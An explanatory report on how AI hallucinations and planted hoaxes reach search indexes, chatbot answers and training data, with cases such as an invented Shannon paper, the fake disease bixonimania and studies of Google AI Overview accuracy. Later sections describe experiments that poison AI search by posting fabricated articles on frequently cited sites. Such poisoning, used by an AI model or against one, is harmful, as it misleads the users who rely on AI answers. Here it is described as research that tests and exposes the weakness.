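# How AI hallucinations spread into search indexes, metadata and training data

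## How a machine's error becomes an indexed page, a record or training data

An AI hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as true, without anyone intending to deceive. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting likely next words from patterns in their training text, so they can produce sentences that are likely but false. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations from ordinary misinformation because they come from this process rather than from a communicator with beliefs or motives. Fact-checking and similar remedies often assume such a communicator.

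A hallucination in a private chat reaches one reader, but it can reach many more once a person or program puts it on a public web page or into a title, caption, transcript or list of references. Search engines store those pages, chatbots look them up to write answers, and AI companies collect them to train new models. One machine's false statement can then reach people through another machine, with nothing to show where it started.

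### One false answer, step by step

In September 2023, people who asked Google whether you can melt an egg could get the answer yes. Tyler Glaiel, a user of the social network X, noticed it, and the technology site Ars Technica confirmed it in *Can you melt eggs?* (2023). The answer came from Quora, a question-and-answer site with a built-in feature that ran on an earlier version of OpenAI's language model. The model had written "Yes, an egg can be melted" and recommended a stove or a microwave. (Eggs set when you heat them. They don't melt.)

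Quora displayed this as the top answer on an ordinary public page. We Got This Covered pointed out in *Can You Melt Eggs?* that a person had answered correctly just below, explaining that heating an egg isn't like melting ice or metal.

Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and save a copy of each page they reach. A snapshot of the public web collected this way is called a crawl. A search engine uses its saved copies to build a search index, the stored record of pages from which it picks results. Google then indexed the Quora page like any other. When someone typed the question, Google's ranking software chose the machine's answer over the human one and showed it as a Featured Snippet, a passage quoted in a box above the ordinary results.

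Since then, search engines have moved from quoting pages to writing answers from them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents that match the question and a language model writes an answer from them. In *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* (May 2026), the radio programme On Point discussed a new Google search bar that gives AI-written answers instead of links. RAG can make answers more accurate because the model has relevant text to work from, but it can also produce a confident answer from a bad page. In February 2025, as Shao recounts, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were fact. People wrote that story, so an AI answer can be wrong even when nothing on the source page was invented by a machine.

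An article about an error can lead a search engine to correct the error or to repeat it. After Google indexed the Ars Technica article about the eggs, the snippet changed to say that eggs cannot be melted. The opposite happened with a better-known mistake of 2024, when Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza, advice that also came from a human joke. Fortune (2024) relayed The Verge's finding that Google was still giving the advice some time later, now citing a Business Insider article about the mistake. An article that debunks a claim has to contain the claim, and software that matches questions to passages can extract the claim without the correction.

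The error can also enter an item's metadata, the text or tags that describe it for machines and catalogues, such as a title, caption, category, transcript or citation record. If a program had titled the Quora page "How to melt an egg", other software could have sorted, recommended or cited the page by that title without processing its text. The human correction on the page would then have made no difference.

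The last steps are filtering and training. A training corpus is the text, images or audio from which a model learns. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that publishes a new snapshot of the public web about once a month. The Mozilla Foundation describes Common Crawl's guiding principle as light curation. The archive deliberately leaves in hate speech, for example, because some researchers want to study it. Model builders therefore filter the text themselves, typically to remove duplicates, spam and unreadable text. A short, grammatical sentence about eggs has none of those faults. Shao adds that limited budgets, the volume of data and ambiguity make subtle hallucinations hard to screen out. It is unknown whether the egg answer ever reached a training corpus, because OpenAI and many other developers won't disclose in detail what they train on.

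### The retrieval route and the training route

An error can reach later users in two ways. The first is retrieval, in which a system looks up the error when a user asks a question, with no retraining. This can take hours or days, because a search engine must first find the page and update its index. It is fairly easy to reverse. If the site deletes or corrects the page, or a better page outranks it, the answer changes once the index is updated. Each copy on another site needs the same treatment.

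On the training route, the error enters a training corpus and a later model learns it. This takes months or years, because a crawler has to capture the page, a developer has to keep it through filtering, and someone has to train and release a model. The error is then much harder to undo, because the model stores what it learned across a huge number of numerical weights, and deleting the original page doesn't change them. Old snapshots also still contain the page, so developers who download them later will get it too.

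The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which has appeared in published scientific papers, probably began as a scanning error rather than a hallucination. Retraction Watch, in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, reported a likely origin suggested by the software engineer Alexander Magazinov. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and faulty digital processing could have joined them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to AI training data and called it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce and that is now nearly impossible to remove. Freethink reported in *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that such phrases can get into a model through large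 datasets like Common Crawl or through more targeted sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and research papers.

In a passage reproduced by the research digest Information for Practice, Snoswell and colleagues write that a keyword filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete legitimate mentions of the phrase, including their own article. Filtering also requires knowing what to look for. This phrase is at least a distinctive string of words, while a sentence with a wrong date or a made-up cooking tip looks like any other.

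Copying makes both routes harder to trace. The egg answer came from a ChatGPT feature on Quora, but a snippet, repost or screenshot can reproduce the sentence without the label. The origin is even harder to detect when a person repeats the claim in their own words, because software that looks for AI style is then checking human writing. Crawl archives lose labels as well. Common Crawl's plain-text files contain only the body text of a page, without its code or images, so they omit a logo marking an answer as AI-written. Once several sites carry a claim, they can also look like independent sources that agree. When Magazinov searched Google Scholar for the nonsense phrase, he got several hits, and each further paper made it look a little more like a real technique.

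### How much of the web AI has written

Researchers' figures for how much of the public web's text is AI-written run from 10% to about half, but nobody has counted the hallucinations on the public web.

The most careful estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, in all languages, and ran detectors over them. Detectors are programs that judge from word choice and phrasing whether a model wrote or edited a text. They miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. If *p* is the true share, *s* the fraction of AI text that the detector catches and *f* the fraction of human text that it wrongly flags, then:

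flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

which gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose *s* is 72% and *f* is 5%, which are round numbers close to what the team measured for its main detector on English text. If that detector flags 20% of pages, the true share is about 22%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this method, with two detectors and separate false-positive rates by language, site type, text length and how well linked the site is. They estimated those rates mainly from 30 snapshots made before 2022, when almost any flag must be a mistake, and estimated the miss rates from texts of known authorship.

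They estimate that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contain text that AI generated or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the two years before. Most variants of the model produced estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. The true uncertainty is wider than the 95% interval because the model assumes that the detectors' error rates shifted once after 2021 and then stayed constant. When the team let the false-positive rate drift continuously in a small pilot, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, because a rise in flags can mean either more AI text or a detector that is getting worse.

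AI text is also more common on less-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to them. In the most-linked tier, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, the share is 11.6%. In the least-linked tier, full of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, it is 27.5%. The two least-linked tiers together hold about 70% of pages and account for nearly four-fifths of the growth since December 2021. A search engine that favours well-linked sites will probably draw less on these tiers, at least for questions that well-linked sites answer, while a corpus built from a crawl will include pages from these tiers unless somebody filters them out.

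In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure. They drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. Pew reports in its methodology that only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and that these pages are not a random subset.

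*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new material. The researchers sampled English-language pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and tested the longest paragraph in the oldest saved copy of each page. By mid-2025, their detector classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The marketing agency Graphite analysed only English articles and listicles of at least 100 words. It estimated that about half of new articles were primarily AI-generated, with little change since early 2025, as Axios reported in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*.

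| Estimate | What it counts | AI share | Correction for detector error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | 23.6% | False flags and misses |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | None |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | None |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | About 35% | None |
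| Graphite, via Axios | New English articles and listicles, to March 2026 | About 50% | False flags only |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from whether they count new pages or all pages. The web holds a lot of text from before 2022 that no chatbot could have written, which lowers the overall AI-written share. This also explains how Graphite can find a plateau while Visokay and colleagues find growth speeding up. If half of all new articles are AI-written year after year, the share among everything online keeps rising towards half. The two 35% figures are less comparable than they seem, because one covers several years of dated pages that were still online in July 2026, while the other covers pages that first appeared around the middle of 2025.

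Language makes Pew's low figure of 10% harder to explain, because Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages are AI-written, against 17.0% of pages with no English. Part of the gap arises because they leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login and navigation pages. They calculate that if those pages were included, their main detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages, which is closer to Pew's figure but still above it. The cut-off for calling a page AI-written probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Both teams used the same open detector, made by the company Pangram, but on English pages from before ChatGPT, Pew's set-up flagged about 1% and Visokay's flagged 4.5%, so Pew's looks stricter. Pew also made no allowance for AI text that the detector missed.

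### AI-written does not mean false

These percentages don't measure errors, because a detector responds to style. It will flag a correct page that a model polished and pass a false one that a person typed. Dolezal and colleagues therefore tested accuracy separately. They had a language model extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates, statistics and names, from each website. They then recruited 50 people to look for evidence on each claim and mark it as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. They used the share of claims refuted in each month as that month's error rate. If AI text were making the web less accurate, the error rate should have risen in months with more AI text.

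The study found no statistically significant increase in false information as AI text spread. The correlation was −0.19, slightly in the opposite direction, with a p-value of 0.27. Yet in the team's survey of US adults, about three-quarters agreed that they were running into false information and hallucinations more often as AI content spread. The study did find that websites became more alike in meaning and more cheerful in tone as AI text increased, so its method could detect a shift if it was large enough.

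The accuracy test was much weaker than the tests for tone and similarity because it relied on people's time. Fifty checkers read five articles each, at most 250 in total, or seven or eight for each month of the study. Samples that small could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. Checkers would also have nothing to refute a made-up person or an invented paper with, so a careful one might well mark the claim as lacking evidence, which would leave it out of the error rate.

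Still, this is a direct measurement of accuracy across the general web, and it does not support the assumption that more AI text means more falsehood. One plausible reason is that much of the new text is routine, such as descriptions of a dog-walking business's services, and gives a model little to get wrong. The human-written web also already contained many false claims.

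## Search engines and chatbots that repeated other chatbots' inventions

A search engine draws its answers from the few pages that best match the question, so one false page among them can be enough to produce a false answer, even if AI text has left the web's average accuracy unchanged. One of the first well-documented examples began with a researcher who was collecting chatbot errors.

### The paper that Claude Shannon never wrote

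In July 2023 Daniel Griffin, an information scientist, asked chatbots to summarise "A Short History of Searching", a paper Claude Shannon supposedly wrote in 1948. Shannon never wrote it, though the date is plausible because he published the founding paper of information theory that year. The chatbots summarised it anyway, and Griffin posted two of their answers on his blog with a disclaimer that they were untrue.

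Griffin also labelled the claim using ClaimReview, a standard format in which fact-checkers state, in code that search engines can read, which claim a page examines and what the verdict is. He later posted the code in *Fact check schemas for my Claude Shannon hallucination test page* (2023). The label dates from 5 July and rates the claim that Shannon wrote the paper as "False".

In late September Griffin found that Microsoft's search engine Bing was presenting the paper as real. According to Sims's TechSpot article *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, both Bing and Google's chatbot Bard had based a consistent but false story about Shannon on Griffin's page. Neither indicated that the material came from a language model. Microsoft then corrected the error in Bing.

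The invented text on Griffin's page certainly came from chatbots, because he ran the chats himself and kept them. On 1 October he updated the label with links to four conversations, on ChatGPT, Pi, Perplexity and Poe. It is less certain that Bing and Bard later repeated his page, because chatbots had already made up a summary of this paper with no page to copy from, and these two could have done the same. However, their answers referred to Griffin's page, which is evidence that they were repeating it.

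Like the article about glue on pizza, his disclaimer had to repeat the claim it was correcting, and it failed in much the same way. The machine-readable label also failed. A label only helps if the software that writes the answer takes it into account, and nothing required Bing or Bard to do so.

A messier case occurred six months earlier. Tech Newsday's *Chatbots poses threat to information ecosystem* (2023) describes how Bing's chatbot cited a false news article claiming that Google had shut Bard down. The article relied on a tweet from Bard and a joke that a person had posted in a comment on the forum Hacker News.

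### Data voids

Microsoft suggested that the Shannon error was more likely because people have written relatively little on the subject. Five years earlier, in 2018, Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, had coined the term "data void" for searches that turn up few or no results. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) also apply the term to searches for which the available material is "deeply problematic". They contrast "basketball", which many people search for and write about, with "underwater basket weaving". They worried mainly that manipulators would fill the gaps on purpose.

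Search engines rank pages against each other, so a false page about underwater basket weaving has far fewer pages to outrank than one about basketball. An invented paper is an extreme case, because before the invention nobody had any reason to write about the paper, even to deny that it existed. The only pages with its title are therefore about the invention. The search may also match genuine pages about Shannon, but they don't mention the paper, and a model that receives both kinds of page has to infer from that omission that something is wrong.

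A person can see when an ordinary page of search results is nearly empty. A written answer doesn't show how few sources it has, because a paragraph based on one blog post looks much like one based on fifty good sources.

Google has offered the same explanation for AI Overviews. After a BBC journalist tested them by planting a joke article about himself, Google said that data voids can lower the quality of results and that it was working to stop Overviews from appearing in such cases.

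### A fictional oil company

In 2026 Justin Elliott, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, ran into a data void while trying to check a fact. He was finishing an investigation that centred on John Calce, a Texas businessman who had tried for years to fund an oil refinery. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), Elliott describes finding the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, another company that Calce had incorporated. The site listed more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil at six hubs around the world. If that was true, ProPublica had missed a multinational business that Calce owned.

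The company exists as a legal entity, but the reporters found no evidence for the rest. Searches for its chief executive, "Sarah Jenkins", and two other executives turned up no trace of them. The links to their LinkedIn profiles were dead. The phone numbers in Texas, the Netherlands, Singapore and China were also dead, and other sites listed the Texas numbers for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and an obstetrician's office.

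When ProPublica searched for the company's name, however, Google's AI Overview produced a long description of it as a genuine business. When Elliott searched for an award claimed on the website, the Overview listed Brownsville among "recent notable recipients" and credited its "rapid expansion".

This makes a common way of checking facts unreliable. Someone who doubts a claim will often search for its most distinctive words. In a data void, that search leads back to the page that made the claim, and the AI answer then looks like a second source. The reporters' searches for the executives were more useful because they found nothing.

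The Overview's text is certainly machine-generated, and strong evidence suggests that the website's is too. The site's code contained a leftover line inviting the user to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". Its domain dated from 2026 and traced back to Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. Elliott calls this only an apparent answer. We also don't know what the builder was asked to make. The site counts as a hallucination only if the builder invented the details unasked, rather than at the request of someone who wanted a fictional multinational.

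### A Google update that never happened

Lily Ray works in search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting pages to rank higher. After a few days at a work summit, she asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest SEO news. Its answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google. Website owners follow core updates closely because they broadly change how Google ranks pages. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray explains that she knew straight away the report was false, because Google hasn't named core updates in years and a real one would have filled her inbox.

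Perplexity had cited two SEO agency blogs. Ray judged the posts to be AI-written, but she reports no detector result and no admission from either agency, so her expert opinion is weaker evidence than the line of code in the Brownsville site. She also calls her account of how the story spread a working theory. In that account, one AI-written article introduces a made-up detail, automated sites copy it, and the copies give later systems more pages to cite. This is plausible, but nobody has established which site copied which.

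The copying may not have been necessary. In January 2026, Ray posted a fake update of her own as a test, and AI Overviews repeated it within 24 hours, with her site as the only source.

Months after Perplexity's report, ChatGPT and Google's AI search features were still describing the September update and its supposed effects, although follow-up questions could lead them to state that it never happened. Ray writes that the false posts are now in training data as well, but her tests don't establish this, because the posts are still in search indexes and retrieval alone would explain the answers.

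More selective searching can help. Ray watched GPT-5.4, then a model for paying ChatGPT users, answer a question about a real core update from March 2026. The model went through six rounds of reasoning and limited some of its searches to the pages of a specialist she trusts. Such searches can help identify invented updates, because if someone who covers every core update hasn't mentioned one, it probably didn't happen.

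### An encyclopedia written by a model

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-generated rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025. By January 2026 its content was appearing in answers from ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, heise online reported in *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, drawing on a test by the Guardian. The Guardian had asked ChatGPT about a dozen questions and counted nine citations of Grokipedia. The Verge reported the same month that, in one firm's data, about 263,000 ChatGPT responses cited Grokipedia and 2.9 million cited English Wikipedia, a ratio of about one to eleven.

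These figures measure how often ChatGPT cites machine-written text and don't show how many of the cited passages were false. Grokipedia does contain bad claims, such as one mentioned by heise online that pornography contributed to the AIDS crisis, but a dozen questions chosen by journalists can't give an error rate for ordinary use. Citation counts can also be too low, since according to heise, ChatGPT gave some answers that clearly seemed to come from Grokipedia without listing it as a source.

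A model can also write encyclopedia articles on subjects that no person has covered. Such articles would fill many data voids with text that looks like a reference work, and a search engine would have little else to compare it with.

### How often AI Overviews are wrong

Nobody has measured how often AI answers repeat claims that another AI system made up. For Google's AI Overviews, researchers have measured whether the answers are correct and whether the cited pages support them, which are both easier to measure.

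*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), is the largest check of whether the pages cited in AI Overviews support their claims. They ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A language model split the Overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each with the text of the cited pages, and found that 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. Two people rechecked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98.

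The true rate could be lower. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, so a claim that Google took from a video would have counted as unsupported. Even if those pages supported every claim that might have come from them, about 5.3% would still be unsupported. Some weather forecasts and school closures had also changed by the time the team saved the pages.

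Health questions gave a much worse result. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic queries for which doctors have written grading criteria. The cited pages supported only 47.1% of the statements the team could check. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its cited pages recommended. The team graded support with HallOumi, an AI model that judges whether a document supports a statement. HallOumi was stricter than people, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated the share at 56.7%, with a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6%.

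The subject alone can't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in their own health category. That category held only 74 Overviews, though, all from trending searches, while the HealthBench questions average 44 words and often describe a complicated situation. The methods also differed, in that Xu's grader accepted vague support, for instance. Oumi, the start-up that made HallOumi, provides some evidence that the questions matter. It used HallOumi on short factual questions and found 67% support, 20 points more than HallOumi found on the health questions.

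Oumi's study, which The New York Times commissioned, also measured accuracy. Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose sources didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, according to Ray, who cites the Times article.

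| Study | Questions | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US searches, spring 2026 | Claims that the cited pages support | 89.0% |
| Oumi, via Agnoli and colleagues | Short factual questions | Statements that the cited pages support | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Statements that the cited pages support | 56.7% after correction |
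| Oumi, via Ortiz | Short factual questions, February 2026 | Correct answers | 91% |

Google rejected Oumi's study, objecting that one AI was grading another, that the benchmark, OpenAI's SimpleQA, has wrong answers in its key, and that the questions don't resemble what people search for. The last objection has some merit, because SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that had caused GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to hallucinate. Overviews may well do better on everyday searches. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid" but that outside testing was crucial.

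Later work also gives some support to the objection to the AI grader. Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi with people on 100 statements. The two disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those HallOumi rejected a statement that people accepted. Oumi's support figures are therefore probably too low. The effect on the accuracy figures is harder to judge. The rise from 85% to 91% is more trustworthy than either number alone, because both rounds used the same questions and any errors in the answer key would have affected both.

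The Times also calculated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That assumes every one of Google's five trillion searches a year produces an Overview. If only 13.7% of searches produce one, as with the trending searches, and 9% of those Overviews are wrong, Google gives about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

None of these support rates would detect a repeated hallucination. An Overview that accurately summarised the Brownsville website would get a perfect score, because the cited page contains every claim. Agnoli and colleagues compared support with accuracy and found no relationship (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations met the doctors' criteria about as well as those with citations. Where doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of Overviews made such a claim.

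One explanation the team offers is that Google's model writes mainly from what it learned in training and finds matching pages afterwards. If so, correcting a cited page would sometimes leave the answer unchanged. The study's results also fit other explanations, such as health pages that are themselves out of date.

### Who is liable for a false answer

German law has long treated ordinary search engines as indirect participants in any harm done by the pages they link to. The operator becomes liable only once someone notifies it of a manifest infringement (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I held that this protection doesn't cover an AI Overview that makes statements of its own. The court treated the Overview as Google's own content and Google as directly liable (LG München I, 2026).

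Two related publishers had brought the case. When people typed the name of their online shop, Verlagshaus24, into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", meaning scam. In January 2026 the Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered complaints and frequent changes of name. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about another business, and the warning didn't mention the publishers. The publishers complained on 2 February. A similar text was still appearing on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked them for more information.

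The court treated the Overview as Google's own statement for several reasons. The Overview had its own wording and structure, added advice on what to do and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had also chosen to offer the feature and controlled its algorithms. The court added that people can use the internet without AI summaries but not without search engines, which is part of why German courts had protected search engines.

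Google argued that users can see from the links that the information comes from other sites, and know they have to check it. The court answered that a false statement doesn't become harmless because a reader could disprove it with more research. It also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. If Google weren't liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue over the invented connection, because no other website had made it.

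The order, an interim injunction from a court of first instance, bars Google from repeating most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google responded that its Overviews are meant to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google also said it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

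A higher court had reached a similar result about two weeks earlier in a case about a business's own chatbot. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a cosmetic surgery clinic whose bot told visitors that the clinic's two directors held specialist titles they did not have. On 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. The legal publisher CMS notes that the court would have held the clinic responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so this ruling isn't final either.

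The Regional Court of Berlin II reached the opposite result on 1 June, in a trademark case. A perfume company had objected to Overviews that named cheaper imitations of its brands and linked to the sellers. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), these texts largely matched the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. The court concluded that users would see the Overviews as a search format and that Google wasn't using the trademarks in its own advertising. SKW Schwarz thinks the Munich and Berlin rulings are compatible because the Munich text went beyond its sources. Another law firm, Grünecker, sees a sharper conflict and prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's own statement could lead companies to block too much.

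It is unclear how these rulings would apply to an answer that repeats a falsehood invented by another AI system. In the Munich case, the falsehood originated in the Overview, whereas the Shannon paper and the Brownsville award were already on a web page when Google or Bing found them. The Munich court's point about wording and structure might cover such an answer, but its main reason was that no linked page made the claims, which would not be true of an answer that repeats a linked page. The court also expects Google to compare an Overview with its sources after a complaint, but this would not reveal an error if the Overview accurately summarized a page containing the falsehood.

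## An invented disease and an invented concept, planted to see where they would go

Lily Ray knew that Perplexity's "September 2025" update was false, but she couldn't determine which site had made it up or which sites had copied it. Anyone who traces a false answer back to its source runs into this problem. Researchers can avoid it by inventing a claim, publishing it on a known date and asking chatbots about it. If a chatbot repeats a detail that existed nowhere else, the detail almost certainly came from the planted page.

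Planted claims are hoaxes that people invent on purpose, but they can still show what happens once a false page is online. The difference between a hoax and a hallucination matters less at that stage, because a search engine can index a page whether a hoaxer or a language model wrote it. Planted claims can't show how often AI systems make things up.

### An eye disease that began on a blog

The best-known planted claim is an eye condition called bixonimania. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made it up with her team in early 2024. Blue light from screens supposedly caused it, and the symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says few of her students understood where language models get their training text. She wanted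 an example she could follow from a loose mention on the web to a "full-blown disease" in chatbots' answers.

The name first appeared on 16 March 2024 in a post on the blogging site Medium, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" The team also published a second post and, on 26 April and 6 May, two preprints, which are scientific papers put online before peer review.

The team filled the preprints with clues that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. His university, Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, does not exist, and neither does the city. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and part of the funding supposedly came from the Professor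 Sideshow Bob Foundation. One paper stated that "this entire paper is made up" and that its participants were "fifty made-up individuals". Even the disease's name was a clue, since doctors use "-mania" only for psychiatric conditions.

The abstract of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), looks much more normal. It describes a randomised trial in which one group received twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks and developed significantly darker skin around the eyes. A careful reader might have been suspicious of the title, which mentions an "r-BS design", or of the wavelength given for the blue light, 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. But RAG systems often give the model only the passages that best match a question, so the model may never receive an admission elsewhere in the paper that the work is made up.

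### What the chatbots answered, and when

By mid-April 2024, according to ThePrint, the major chatbots were treating the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it an "intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it and advised seeing an ophthalmologist. Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease.

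The chatbots gave these answers in mid-April, when neither preprint was online, so the only planted text they could have found was on the blog. The answers therefore don't show that chatbots missed the jokes in the preprints, as news reports usually claim. Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots did pick up the preprints too, which surprised her because she had expected some filter to keep them out.

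The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Smithsonian magazine reports that some questions named bixonimania, while others asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

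### The citation in a medical journal

In November 2024 the disease appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 real patients at an Indian hospital who had periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. Patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for mild cases. While discussing screens, the paper described bixonimania, which happened to offer a cause for this pattern, as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

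NDTV treats the citation as a sign that researchers rely on references supplied by AI. That may be what happened here, but the cited page exists, unlike the references that chatbots invent, so an ordinary search could also have found it. The journal's reviewers did not stop the citation, and its full title, including "r-BS design", appeared in the reference list.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed article now mentioned it. This is plausible, but in the interview she does not compare chatbots' answers from before and after the article appeared.

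Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. Nature reported on the hoax on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the second *Bixonimania* preprint, which had been online for almost two years, for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

### Whether the models looked it up or learned it

Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment with training in mind, and she describes Common Crawl as the start of the process. But the chatbots' answers of April 2024 appeared about a month after the first blog post, too soon to have come from training. The chatbots must have either searched the web or made up an answer from the wording of the question.

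The second possibility is a real concern, as it was with the Shannon paper. The team could have tested for it by asking chatbots about a similar disease name that it had never published, but there is no such comparison in the accounts of the experiment. The answers to questions about symptoms are better evidence, because if a chatbot uses the word "bixonimania" when the user hasn't typed it, the word must have come from the planted text or from something that quoted it.

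Training could explain some of the later answers, since the blog posts and preprints stayed online long enough for several crawls to capture them. This could be tested by switching off web search and comparing a model whose training text ends before March 2024 with a newer one. If only the newer model could describe the disease, it probably learned about it in training. Osmanovic Thunström doesn't describe such a test, and she points out that chatbots also use live information from the internet.

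Publicity has since spoiled the original test, so a fair repeat would need a new invented disease. NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström posted about the experiment, and several more corrected theirs after Nature's article. A search for bixonimania now finds a Wikipedia article and many news reports that call it a hoax, so a chatbot can give the right answer by summarising them, even if it is no better at detecting a fake disease.

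Results were more mixed for another joke disease, "Kyloren syndrome", named after a Star Wars character. The Decoder found that Google's AI Overview presented it as a medical fact, while ChatGPT's search noted that the term came from a parody article and Perplexity didn't cite the article at all. Because results can differ between systems, a good test needs many systems and repeated questions.

### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

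Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran such a test on ten AI search tools. Four of them (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) mainly serve the English-language web, and the other six are Chinese. The team first asked each tool 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations to learn which sites each one favoured. It then tried to open accounts and post on 22 frequently cited sites, and found neither step very hard for a newcomer on 15 of them.

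For the main experiment, the team invented the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which supposedly reduced cavitation (the formation of vapour bubbles) in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. It also made up a keyboard and a false statistic about AI replacing junior programmers. ChatGPT drafted articles on these topics, and the researchers edited them. They posted one article per topic on each of nine sites in April 2026, then asked every tool five questions per topic each day for a week.

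Before posting, the team asked all ten tools about the protocol and the keyboard. They required that fewer than 5% of the tools make any specific factual claim about either invention, which with ten tools means that none did. This check showed that the tools weren't already inventing their own descriptions, and the bixonimania experiment seems to have lacked one like it. People had already written a lot about AI and programmers, so for that topic the team checked that the false details were absent.

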